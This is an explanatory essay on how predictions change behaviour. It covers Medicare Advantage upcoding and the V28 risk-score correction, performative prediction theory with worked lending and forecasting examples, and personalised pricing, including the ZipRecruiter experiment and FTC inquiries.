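MedPAC estimates that in 2026 the government will pay private plans $76 billion (14 per cent) more than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. Upcoding and fuller recording together add $22 billion. *Favourable selection* adds $57 billion, because private plans attract people who cost less than the formula predicts, even without any action by the plans. Without these effects, the government would pay private plans about $3 billion less than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare.

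Most of the industry-supported criticism discussed in Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) concerns selection. For example, the data company Inovalon, with support from an insurers' association, concluded that private plans attract costlier people. The article, co-written by a former vice chair of MedPAC, objects that the study followed only 10,287 people who joined private plans within three months of turning 65. Even if Inovalon were right about them, its result would be weak evidence about the other 35 million or so people in private plans.

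The $22 billion remains after two attempts to correct for the difference in recording. By law, the government must cut private plans' risk scores by at least 5.9 per cent, and it has never cut them by more than that. MedPAC projects that private plans' scores in 2026 will be about 10 per cent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare before the cut, and about 4 per cent higher after it. A cut of 9.3 per cent would remove the whole difference.

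A uniform cut also penalises insurers that record diagnoses no more often than traditional Medicare does. Among the ten largest insurers in 2024, scores ranged from about 8 per cent below traditional Medicare's level to about 20 per cent above it. MedPAC illustrates the effect on competition with three hypothetical plans that cover the same people at the same cost. Of the two with ordinary quality ratings, the one that records more diagnoses receives $52 a month per customer for extra benefits, and the other receives $15. The third plan has the top quality rating but receives only $49.

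The second correction is a new formula called V28, which the government phased in between 2024 and 2026. It removes some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often and limits the payment for others. For instance, private plans recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, but diabetes with complications far more often. V28 pays the same for both. Like the robust rule in the Kenyan experiment, it makes gaming less rewarding but gives up some information, since a patient with complications presumably costs more to treat.

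V28 seems to have worked so far. MedPAC estimates that in 2024 private plans' scores would have been about 18 per cent too high under the old formula and 9 per cent too high under V28, before the 5.9 per cent cut. But MedPAC had V28 data only for 2024, and its projections for 2025 and 2026 don't explicitly allow for insurers adapting to the new formula. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, expect them to adapt. Overpayments from coding grew from 2020 to 2023, after the 5.9 per cent cut had taken full effect, and companies already sell training and AI tools designed for V28.

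From 2027, the government will also ignore diagnoses from record searches if they are not linked to a doctor's visit. It expects this to reduce payments by about 1.5 per cent. KFF found that unlinked diagnoses made up only a third of the diagnoses that record searches added in 2022, and insurers may respond to the rule by linking more diagnoses to visits.

### Why monitoring helped and upcoding didn't

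Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition explains much of the difference between the two cases. A driver who wants a better monitoring score has few easier options than driving more gently, at least while the device is in the car. A health insurer can cheaply raise a patient's risk score by searching old records for diagnoses. Better care doesn't raise the score, and curing an illness may lower it. The fixed payment gives insurers a reason to keep patients healthy and costs down, but that incentive doesn't come from the recorded diagnoses.

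The car insurer also pays for its own mistakes. If it gives large discounts to people who drive carefully for only six months, their later claims reduce its profit, and it has the data and the motive to correct the discount. When the Medicare formula overpays, taxpayers and patients bear the cost. MedPAC estimates that the whole $76 billion adds about $175 a year to the premium of each person in Medicare, including those in traditional Medicare, who get none of the private plans' extra benefits.

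The government could fit the formula to private plans' own records and costs instead. In the example with 20 sick people, the basic payment would then fall to $8,000, the payment for the illness would rise to $4,000, and the total would be correct. MedPAC warns that the data private plans submit are still incomplete. Refitting would remove the average overpayment, but an insurer that recorded more diagnoses than its competitors would still receive more for the same patients.

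## Performative prediction: models that change what they predict

Medicare revised its payment formula because insurers had learned to profit from the old one, and they will probably adapt to the new one too. Lenders face a similar cycle when they refit a credit model using data from borrowers whose behaviour and interest rates depended on the last model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of this cycle, which covers whether repeated refitting eventually produces a stable model and whether that model is any good.

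In ordinary machine learning, a lender assumes that its borrowers' data come from a fixed distribution and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to income, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results when the lender uses that model. They call D the *distribution map*. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

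PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(*z*; θ) ], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

Here *z* is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, for example the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so refitting leaves it unchanged. A lender can test for stability by collecting data under its current model and refitting, but this doesn't test for optimality because the data don't show what borrowers would do under a model the lender has never used. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*.

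Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Its distribution map replaces each person's features with her best response to the model and leaves her outcome unchanged. The lender's best rule, given that everyone responds, is the performatively optimal one. In the earlier example, where a point costs $4 and approval is worth $200, this is the threshold of 650. It is also stable, because good borrowers all reach 650 and bad ones stay below 600, so nobody in the lender's data has a score that would show the threshold is too high.

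The distribution map describes what people do in response to a model but leaves out their motives. Perdomo and colleagues assume that people's data change smoothly with the model, rather than modelling what people want. Podimata sees this as the main difference between their work and the rest of the field. The theory can therefore cover both an applicant who borrows from her sister and one who defaults because her interest rate is too high. But it can't predict how the response would change if a new law made credit repair more expensive. Lucas thought forecasters needed a model of people's aims to answer such questions.

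### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, an example that can easily be adapted to lending. Suppose each borrower either rents her home (*x* = +1) or owns it (*x* = −1), and the lender wants to predict whether she will be late with a payment this year. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θ*x*. The true chance is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where μ is the effect of housing by itself and ε is the effect of the prediction. A higher predicted risk brings a higher interest rate, which makes late payment more likely.

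Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.25. If the lender ignores housing (θ = 0), 60 per cent of renters and 40 per cent of owners are late. (Real borrowers are late far less often, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The lender refits its model to these data and gets θ = 0.1. It now predicts that 60 per cent of renters will be late and charges them more, which raises the share who are late to 62.5 per cent. When the lender uses θ, the best fit to the resulting data is μ + εθ, so retraining gives 0.1, 0.125, 0.131 and so on. These values approach the point where θ = μ + εθ, which is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.133.

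To find the optimal model, start with the squared error. If the true chance is *q* and the prediction is *f*, the average squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *f*)². The first part comes from the uncertainty of the outcome itself, and the second from getting the chance wrong. Substituting the formulas above gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.2.

| θ | Predicted chance for renters | Share of renters who are late | Squared error |
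|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.233 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The optimal model has a lower error than the stable model, even though it overstates renters' risk by 5 percentage points and the stable model predicts that risk exactly. Its error is lower because it makes outcomes more predictable. By exaggerating the difference between the groups, it raises renters' chance of paying late to 65 per cent and lowers owners' to 35 per cent, and a 65 per cent chance is easier to predict than a 63.3 per cent one. If there are as many renters as owners, the lender shifts some late payments from owners to renters without changing the total.

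Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a change in performative risk into *learning*, or fitting the current data better, and *steering*, or moving people towards data that are easier to fit. Going from the stable model to the optimal one makes the fit to the current data worse by 0.0044, but steering reduces the error by 0.0067. How much a firm can gain by steering depends on its performative power. A lender that kept refitting as usual would undo the gain, because refitting from θ = 0.2 gives 0.15, then 0.1375, and continues back towards 0.133.

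### When retraining settles down

In 1928, long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a public economic forecast generally can't come true, because it changes what people do. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1 and the outcome changes continuously with it, at least one possible forecast must come true. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, it must equal the outcome at some point.

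That argument doesn't show whether retraining would find the right forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data change when the model does. The distance between the distributions that two models produce is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the lending example, ε is 0.25.

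The other two constants describe the loss. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss (its rate of change as θ changes) shifts when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best fit, so changes in the data can't move the best fit very far.

Changing the model by one unit changes the data by at most ε, which changes the best fit by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, every round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point, and after *k* rounds the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)*ᵏ* times the original distance. In the lending example, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio equals ε, which is 0.25, and each refit removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

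Suppose instead that a lender forecasts its average loss on a loan. It would lose $100 if it forecast no loss, and each dollar of forecast loss raises the interest rate enough to add 60 cents to the actual loss. Retraining gives forecasts of $100, $160 and $196, which approach $250. If each forecast dollar added $1.20 instead, the forecasts would go from $100 to $220 to $364 and keep growing. Here too β equals γ, so retraining converges only if ε is below 1.

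Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions does not hold. The loss must be strongly convex, but the two most common losses in machine learning, squared error and log loss, generally are not unless the modeller adds a penalty for large parameters. (Squared error is strongly convex in the lending example only because *x* is always +1 or −1.) The distribution map also cannot have jumps, so the guarantee does not cover many real decisions. For example, a school that gives extra help to every student below a certain score causes a jump at that score.

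Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. If θₛ is stable and θₒ is optimal, then

‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2*L*ε/γ,

where *L* limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the lending example, if θ has to stay between 0 and 0.5 so that every prediction is a valid probability, *L* is 1 and the bound is 0.25. The actual distance is 0.067. The bound is reassuring only when people respond weakly to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which performative risk has a simple bowl shape, so that a predictor can find the lowest point by gradual search.

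### Populations that remember

The original theory assumes that a model always produces the same data, whichever models came before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) lets the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model. This makes retraining harder to stabilise. If ε limits the effect of both the model and the previous distribution, retraining converges when ε < 1/(1 + β/γ), a threshold of ½ when β equals γ.

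In the example of forecast losses, suppose each dollar of last year's actual losses also adds 60 cents to this year's, because borrowers who fell behind are still in trouble. The lender's new forecast equals last year's losses, so each dollar of those losses adds $1.20 to this year's, 60 cents directly and 60 cents through the forecast, and the forecasts grow without limit. When losses didn't carry over from year to year, the 60-cent effect of the forecast was small enough for the forecasts to settle.

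Memory also lets the theory represent people who learn about a new rule late. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, one group responds to the current model, another to the model before it, and so on, so the slower groups prepare for a rule the lender has already replaced. A lender could wait until everyone has caught up before refitting. Brown and colleagues found that this takes about as many rounds as refitting every time but requires fewer refits.

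### Learning how people respond

A lender can find the optimal model only if it knows how people respond. In the example with renters and owners, it could learn ε by randomly assigning borrowers to different models. With θ = 0, 60 per cent of renters would be late, and with θ = 0.4, 70 per cent would be. Dividing the 0.1 difference in the share who are late by the 0.4 difference in θ gives ε = 0.25. The lender can then calculate that the optimal θ is 0.2 without trying it.

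Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study this method when the lender's assumptions about the response are partly wrong. They prove that the resulting model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most twice the sum of two errors. One comes from the wrong assumptions, and more data can't reduce it. The other comes from limited data, and in many problems four times as much data halves it. A method that makes no such assumptions avoids the first error but learns much more slowly. For one such method, with ten parameters, halving the guaranteed bound on the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

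The robust rule in the Kenyan phone experiment came from this method. Such experiments cost money, and a lender that tries out bad models on real borrowers will overcharge some of them. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) limits both problems by alternating between trying out new models and using the best estimate so far.

Existing records are a poor substitute for an experiment. If a lender's predictions depend smoothly on borrowers' features and nothing else, borrowers with the same features always get the same prediction, so the lender can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that separating them may be possible if the predictions were partly random or could take only a few values. The lender must also have recorded the predictions, which is easy to neglect when nobody expects them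 to matter.

### Stability without assumptions about people

When people respond more strongly than the theorem allows, a stable model may be impossible to find in practice. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that just past that threshold, finding one is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for that problem.

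Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by letting the predictor choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would do better, on average, on the data the mixture produces. Their proof uses *no-regret* algorithms, which update a model after each new observation. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. The algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the data.

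Suppose a navigation service publishes the chance that a bridge will be jammed. If it announces 50 per cent or more, drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear. If it announces less, they all take the bridge and it jams. No single forecast is stable, because none matches the outcome it produces. A service that refits its forecast to the latest day alternates between 100 per cent and zero and is wrong every day. If it instead forecasts the average of all past days, its forecasts run 100, 0, 50, 33, 50, 40, 50, 43, and approach 50. Refitting to the whole history is a no-regret algorithm for squared error. If the service picks at random among its forecasts from *T* days, Farina and Perdomo's result guarantees that no fixed forecast would have an average squared error more than (ln *T* + 1)/*T* lower. This bound is 0.056 after 100 days and 0.001 after 10,000.

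The proof needs no assumption about how drivers respond. A no-regret algorithm works even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data, and drivers responding to a forecast can't be harder to handle than that opponent. The same argument covers populations with memory and several predictors at once. Farina and Perdomo don't need the condition in earlier results for several predictors, which required the squares of the predictors' εβ/γ ratios to add up to less than 1. Four lenders with a ratio of 0.5 each would already fail that condition.

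However, a lender that follows this method has to keep its old models and pick one at random for each applicant. Two people with identical records could then pay different rates purely by chance, which regulators and borrowers might not accept. Farina and Perdomo prove only that the mixture is stable, and they say finding conditions under which stable models are also optimal is an important open question.

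### Accurate predictions and good outcomes

A stable model can even be the least accurate one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, studies predictions that affect outcomes but leave features unchanged. He proves that forecasters can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they produce, if they may randomise slightly. He also gives an example in which the true chance of an event is always one percentage point away from the forecast, on the side nearer to 50 per cent. Forecasts of about 50 per cent match the outcomes on average and are stable, but their squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in the example. A forecast of zero makes the event happen 1 per cent of the time, so its squared error is only 0.01.

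A forecast of 100 per cent is just as accurate, because the event then happens 99 per cent of the time. If the event is a default, this forecast leads nearly everyone to default while the other leaves nearly everyone solvent, yet both have the same performative risk. The theory can account for such differences if the loss includes them, for instance by counting each default as a cost, but its results about stability hold whether or not it does.

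Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a high predicted risk, and the patient then dies. The prediction would look accurate in the hospital's records, and refitting the model would reveal no reason to change it.

Aiming for accuracy can also weaken useful warnings. In the example with renters and owners, suppose the lender offers budgeting help to borrowers it considers risky instead of charging them more, so that ε is −0.25. The stable θ is then 0.08 and the optimal θ is 0.067. The optimal model gives renters a lower predicted risk, so they get less help and slightly more of them pay late.

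### What anyone has measured

Some of the theory's assumptions fit real lending badly. Like Jagadeesan and colleagues' model of retraining, the theory assumes the lender sees outcomes even for the people it rejects. The basic version also assumes that only the model changes the data. Defaults rise in a recession whatever model a lender uses, so a lender that sees its model getting worse can't easily tell how much of the decline the model caused.

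Researchers have also seldom measured sensitivity, on which the convergence theorem depends. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but they assumed how borrowers would respond. In their simulation, people shift each feature they can change by ε times its weight in the model, and Perdomo and colleagues chose the value of ε themselves. The simulation shows how retraining behaves at different sensitivities, but not which sensitivities are realistic.

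The Kenyan experiment comes closer to measuring sensitivity, although it did not test a working lender. Participants could change their texts far more easily than their calls, so sensitivity varied widely between features. The theorem's ε has to be large enough to cover the feature that is easiest to change, so one easily gamed feature could violate the condition for the whole model.

One of the few tests of a deployed system comes from Wisconsin, where the state gave schools a dropout risk score for every student in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023. If the warnings worked, they should have been self-negating, because students flagged as high-risk would graduate more often than similar students who were not. Farina and Perdomo cite a study that found this difference in graduation rates at the cut-off for the high-risk label, but they don't give its size or margin of error. *Bridging Prediction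 and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state didn't tell schools how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what help students received. Even if the warnings raised graduation rates, the state would have trouble finding out which kind of help was responsible.

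## Predicted willingness to pay and the loss of bargaining power

A seller that predicts the most a customer would pay hopes to be right, because it can then charge her almost that much. In contrast, a school that predicts which students will drop out hopes its predictions will turn out wrong because its warnings brought those students help.

Suppose a woman would pay up to $100 for headphones that cost a shop $40. Economists call the $100 her *willingness to pay*. If she buys the headphones, she and the shop share a gain of $60, and the price determines how they split it. At $70, each gets $30, while at $99, she gets $1 and the shop gets $59. Her part of the gain is her *consumer surplus*. A shop that doesn't know her limit would be unwise to ask for $99, since many customers would leave, so its ignorance protects her even if she never haggles.

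The argument that prediction removes this protection has four premises:

1. The seller can estimate what she would pay.
2. It can make her a final offer, which she must accept or refuse.
3. She has no equally good alternative.
4. She can't hide what she would pay, or buy from another customer who paid less.

If all four premises hold, the buyer's best response is to accept any price below her limit, and the seller takes most of the gain. The reasoning is sound, so the dispute is about how often the premises are true and what happens when they are only partly true.

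### Six buyers and a little information

Suppose a seller has six potential customers and no production costs. Three would pay up to $10 and three up to $4. If the seller has to set one price, it charges $10 and earns $30 from three customers, because charging $4 would earn only $24 from all six. The three who buy pay their limit and the other three go without, so no customer gets any surplus. If the seller can predict each customer's limit, it charges three of them $10 and the other three $4. It then earns $42, and all six customers buy but still get no surplus.

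Now suppose a data company tells the seller only which of two groups each customer is in. One group contains two high buyers and all three low buyers, and the other contains the remaining high buyer. In the larger group, a price of $4 brings in $20 from five people, and a price of $10 brings in $20 from two. The seller loses nothing by charging $4, and if it charges that price, the two high buyers save $6 each.

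| What the seller knows | Prices | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall mix | $10 for everyone | $30 | $0 |
| Which group each buyer is in | $4 for five buyers, $10 for one | $30 | $12 |
| Each buyer's limit | $10 for three buyers, $4 for three | $42 | $0 |

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proved that such information can produce almost any division of the gains. Buyers can't end up worse off than if they bought nothing, the seller can't earn less than it would with one price, and the two together can't get more than the whole gain from trade. Every outcome within those limits is possible with some way of grouping the buyers. In the example, the possible outcomes form a triangle on a graph of profit against surplus, and the three rows of the table are its corners. So knowing that a seller has more data about its customers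 isn't enough to tell whether those customers will gain or lose.

In the paper's 2013 version, Bergemann and colleagues explain how to build the groups that are best for buyers. The first group contains everyone with the lowest limit, plus an equal fraction of each higher type, just enough that the seller would earn the same from the lowest price as from its original single price. If three buyers have a limit of 4 and the original price is 10, the group needs *x* buyers with a limit of 10, where 4(3 + *x*) = 10*x*, so *x* is 2. Each later group is built the same way from the remaining buyers, starting with the next-lowest limit. Every buyer is offered a price they are willing to pay, the seller earns what it did before, and buyers get the rest of the gains from trade.

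Buyers in this example had no surplus to lose. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) gives an example in which buyers do. Six people are willing to pay at most $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6 for a product. The best single price is $4 (a tiny production cost breaks the tie with $3), which earns $12 and leaves the top two buyers with a total surplus of $3. With perfect prediction, the seller can charge each person their maximum, which raises profit to $21 and eliminates the buyers' surplus.

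Rougher predictions can leave buyers better or worse off than a single price would. In one of Dubé and Misra's groupings, the seller can tell apart the $1 buyer, the $2 and $3 buyers, and the other three. It charges the groups $1, $2 and $4, earns $17, and leaves buyers $4, which is more than they had with one price. But suppose the three groups are instead the bottom three buyers, the $4 buyer, and the top two. The seller then charges $2, $4 and $5 and earns $18, so it prefers this grouping, which leaves buyers only $2.

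It therefore matters who designs the groups. A seller that could choose its own data would identify everyone exactly. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company with data on many shoppers might release it in a form that helps them, perhaps under pressure from regulators. The company would have to treat identical people differently, as in the first example, where two of the three high buyers pay $4 and the third pays $10. Shoppers who knew how the company used their data would still have reason to disguise what they would pay.

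### How each premise can fail

Sellers' estimates are never exact, which protects customers to some extent. Suppose customers' limits are spread evenly between nothing and $20. A seller with one price charges $10 and earns $5 per potential customer. Customers gain an average of $2.50 each, counting the difference between limit and price for those who buy and nothing for those who don't. If the seller can place every customer in the correct $4 band, it earns the most by charging most of them the bottom of their band. Someone whose limit is between $8 and $12 pays $8, because a price of $10 would drive away half the customers in that band. The seller now earns $8.20 per potential customer, and customers gain an average of $1.70. With perfect prediction, the seller would earn $10 and customers would gain nothing.

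CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly defends personalised pricing by arguing that many stores deliberately price below their best guess of what a customer would pay. This is a good reason to doubt that sellers will take the whole gain, but a weaker one to think that customers do better than they would with one price, and in this example they do worse.

Knowing a customer's limit also doesn't give the seller the power to make her pay it. If the headphone shop asks for $99 and the woman walks out, it would still gain by selling to her at $70. If she expects the shop to lower its price, she will wait. When both sides can keep making offers and lose about equally from delay, they are more likely to settle near the middle of the range both would accept than at $99, even if the shop knows her exact limit.

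A final offer is more believable on a website, where there is nobody to haggle with. A shop with thousands of customers also has a reason to hold firm, since giving in to one may teach the others to wait. But many shops do send discounts to people who seem about to leave. In a report on pricing technology, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) describe a hypothetical pharmacy that sends discount codes to occasional buyers it might lose, but not to regular customers, who would buy anyway. A customer who learns that abandoning a full basket brings a discount regains some bargaining power.

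When firms compete, prediction can benefit customers. Suppose two shops sell rival headphones that, for simplicity, cost nothing to make, and every customer buys one pair. Half the customers prefer shop A's and half prefer shop B's, and the extra amount they would pay for their favourite is spread evenly between $0 and $10. If each shop must charge all its customers the same price, both charge $10. A shop that cut its price to $9 would raise its share of customers only from 50 to 55 per cent, which is not quite enough to make up for the lower price.

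If both shops can see every customer's preference, Shop B will cut its price to almost zero to win a customer who would pay $3 more for A's headphones, so A can charge her only $3. Each customer pays only the extra amount that their preferred headphones are worth to them, which averages $5, and the shops' combined revenue falls by half. The shops can't easily avoid this, because each would gain by using predictions if the other didn't.

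This result depends on both shops having the data. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) cites research by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can. The result also depends on customers comparing prices. A 2025 FTC blog post argues that the potential for harm is greatest when prices are opaque and other sellers are hard to find. It gives the example of car buyers, who often learn the true cost only after spending a lot of time and effort on the purchase. A second shop does little to protect customers who check only one, and a seller may be able to predict who those customers are.

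Resale limits what a seller can do with its predictions. In the first six-buyer example, a low buyer who pays $4 could resell to a high buyer for $7. Both would be $3 better off, and the seller would lose a $10 sale. This could happen with headphones, but not with a loan, a taxi ride or an airline ticket in the passenger's name. Customers can also try to look less willing to pay than they are, which is easier when they know what information the seller uses.

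### The ZipRecruiter experiment

Dubé and Misra tested personalised prices on real customers of ZipRecruiter, an American job site that is free for job seekers and charges employers a monthly subscription. They studied small employers who were about to subscribe for the first time, typically with fewer than 50 staff and one to three jobs to fill. The standard price was $99 a month. Serving another customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so its revenue was close to its profit.

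In the first experiment, in September 2015, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten prices, from $19 to $399, chosen at random. The site had been charging far less than it profitably could. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed by only a quarter, from 24 to 18 per cent.

Dubé and Misra then estimated how different employers responded to price. Before seeing a quote, every employer had to give details about its business and the job, such as the state, the type of work and the benefits on offer. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these details into 133 variables and fitted a regression that discards weak predictors. They refitted it 100 times with different random weights on the employers to measure how uncertain the estimates were, then chose the prices with the highest expected profit given that uncertainty.

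The best single price was $327. The best personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. ZipRecruiter's managers would not charge more than $499, partly because they feared annoying customers, so Dubé and Misra also calculated the results with that limit. The table gives their estimates per prospective customer, including those who didn't subscribe.

| Pricing | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
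|---|---|---|
| $327 for everyone | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised, at most $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |
| Personalised, no limit | $46.57 | $71.41 |

Without a price limit, personalised prices raise revenue by 19 per cent and reduce customers' surplus by 25 per cent. Customers lose about $24 each and ZipRecruiter gains less than $8. Much of the loss benefits nobody, because very high quotes drive away employers who would have subscribed at $327. With perfect prediction, the seller would gain more than buyers lost. With the $499 limit, revenue still rises by 8 per cent and customers' surplus falls by only 2 per cent.

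That autumn, a second experiment tested the predictions on new customers. About a quarter saw the old price of $99, about a quarter saw $249, and the rest saw a personalised price of up to $499. Average revenue was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 respectively, close to what the model had predicted. Personalised prices earned 84 per cent more than the old price but only 10 per cent more than charging everyone $249, and the second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the gain came from finding out that the old price was too low, which requires no personal data.

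The effect on customers is less certain than the effect on revenue, because nobody can observe surplus directly. At $327, about 12 per cent of prospective customers would subscribe. For surplus to average $95 across all prospective customers, subscribers must on average value a month's service at roughly $800 more than they pay. That valuation is far above the highest price in the experiment, so the $95 estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people would respond to untested prices. About a quarter of the unlimited personalised prices were also above the tested range.

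Dubé and Misra estimate that 63 per cent of customers would get a personalised price below $327, and conclude that most customers would benefit. Those offered the lower prices tended to be small companies hiring part-time staff, while larger employers offering full-time jobs with good benefits got higher prices. Someone who cares about inequality might therefore prefer personalised prices even though total surplus falls.

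However, the 63 per cent figure is a share of everyone who got a quote, most of whom would not subscribe, and it depends on comparing the personalised prices with $327. Dubé and Misra chose $327 because a company that had studied its customers would eventually charge about that much. ZipRecruiter never did, and instead raised its price to $249 after the first experiment and kept that as its base price for more than five years. The median personalised price was $277, so $249 would have been cheaper for most customers, and total surplus was 11 per cent lower under the capped personalised prices. Nobody in the second experiment got a personalised price below the original $99.

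ZipRecruiter was well placed to charge personalised prices. It quoted each price privately, just before asking for a credit card. An employer that lied about the job to get a lower price would have received worse candidates, because the site used the same answers to match applicants. It would also have struggled to guess which of 133 variables to change. Even so, the unlimited personalised prices earned only about 30 per cent of what perfect prediction would have. Dubé and Misra didn't study how rivals would respond, and they note that customers might resent personalised prices more in a consumer market, where they could compare them.

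The experiment also agrees with what Bergemann and colleagues proved about information. Dubé and Misra sorted the employers' answers into six types, such as location and job category, and calculated the most profitable prices for 62 combinations of them. Every combination left customers with less total surplus than a single price of $327. But customers sometimes did worse when prices were based on less data. When prices depended only on the job category, customers got over $1 less surplus each than when ZipRecruiter could also use the type of employment, the type of company and the number of openings. A rule that bans some kinds of data could therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect.

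### What counts as a personalised price

Prices that change, or that differ between people, are often not personalised.

| Kind of price | What it depends on | Can two people see different prices at the same place and time? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Demand, supply, stock or the weather | No |
| Personalised | Data about the buyer | Yes |
| Random test | Chance | Yes |
| Risk-based | The expected cost of serving the buyer | Yes |

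A taxi fare that triples when a concert ends is a dynamic price, because everyone leaving the concert faces it. The price of a loan or an insurance policy has to vary with the customer's risk, as the FTC's proposed policy accepts. But our loan applicant's 15.9 per cent is a personalised price in the sense used here, because the lender set it just below the highest rate she would accept, regardless of her risk of default.

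Random price tests, such as those on the grocery delivery service Instacart, are harder to classify. Two neighbours who compare their phones and find different prices for the same eggs can rule out dynamic pricing, but they can't tell whether the app used their data or set the prices at random. To find out, they would have to compare many products. If one neighbour nearly always pays more, the app is probably using something about her, and if each pays more about half the time, chance is more likely. ZipRecruiter's first experiment set prices at random, regardless of employers' answers. A month later, the company used the results to set prices for other employers. Sellers can therefore use random tests to develop personalised pricing, or just to find the best single price.

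Discounts make the distinction even less clear. *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (Novak, 2026) quotes a former Texas consumer protection official who defends loyalty schemes, in which shoppers knowingly exchange their purchase history for lower prices. But raising the list price and then sending most customers a personal coupon has the same result as charging each of them a different price. A seller can also leave prices unchanged and change which products people see first. FTC staff describe a hypothetical shop that identifies a new parent and puts the more expensive baby thermometers at the top of her search results.

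### How common it is

Nobody outside the industry knows how many sellers set prices this way. The best-known evidence is the FTC staff report of January 2025, which used documents from six companies that supply or advise on pricing technology: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. Together they had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothes shops and online casinos. The companies' tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history, abandoned purchases and mouse movements.

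Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the findings showed that retailers frequently use personal information to set tailored prices. The report supports a more limited claim, because it covers tools that set one price for a whole group of stores as well as tools that target individuals. The 250 clients therefore cannot all be counted as companies that personalise prices. Some of the six suppliers denied that their products were designed or used for that purpose. According to an FTC press release, all the examples in the report are hypothetical because the agency has to protect companies' confidential information. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the agency should have waited for a complete, fact-based report.

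Several of the suppliers also said their tools increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, and several said they raised profit margins by 1 to 4 per cent. These figures are sales claims and include gains from automating ordinary price changes. Academic estimates vary widely. Dubé and Misra cite a study which found that using demographic data alone to set prices would have raised Netflix's profits by only 0.8 per cent. They suggest that such small gains may explain why large-scale examples of personalised pricing have been rare.

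In a policy proposed in August 2026, the FTC, which Ferguson now chairs, says that the extent of personalised pricing is "not well understood". A New York law has exposed some cases by requiring sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price. Novak reports that Washington Post subscribers learned from such a notice how the newspaper had set their price, and that a lawsuit followed in June 2026. The notice is better evidence of personalised pricing than a difference between two prices, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm estimated the most that subscribers would pay.

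Better evidence may come from an inquiry that the FTC opened in October 2026. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, names the nine companies that must explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. The orders don't mean that the FTC has found that any of them personalises prices or breaks the law. Their answers are due 45 days after they receive the orders, around mid-December.

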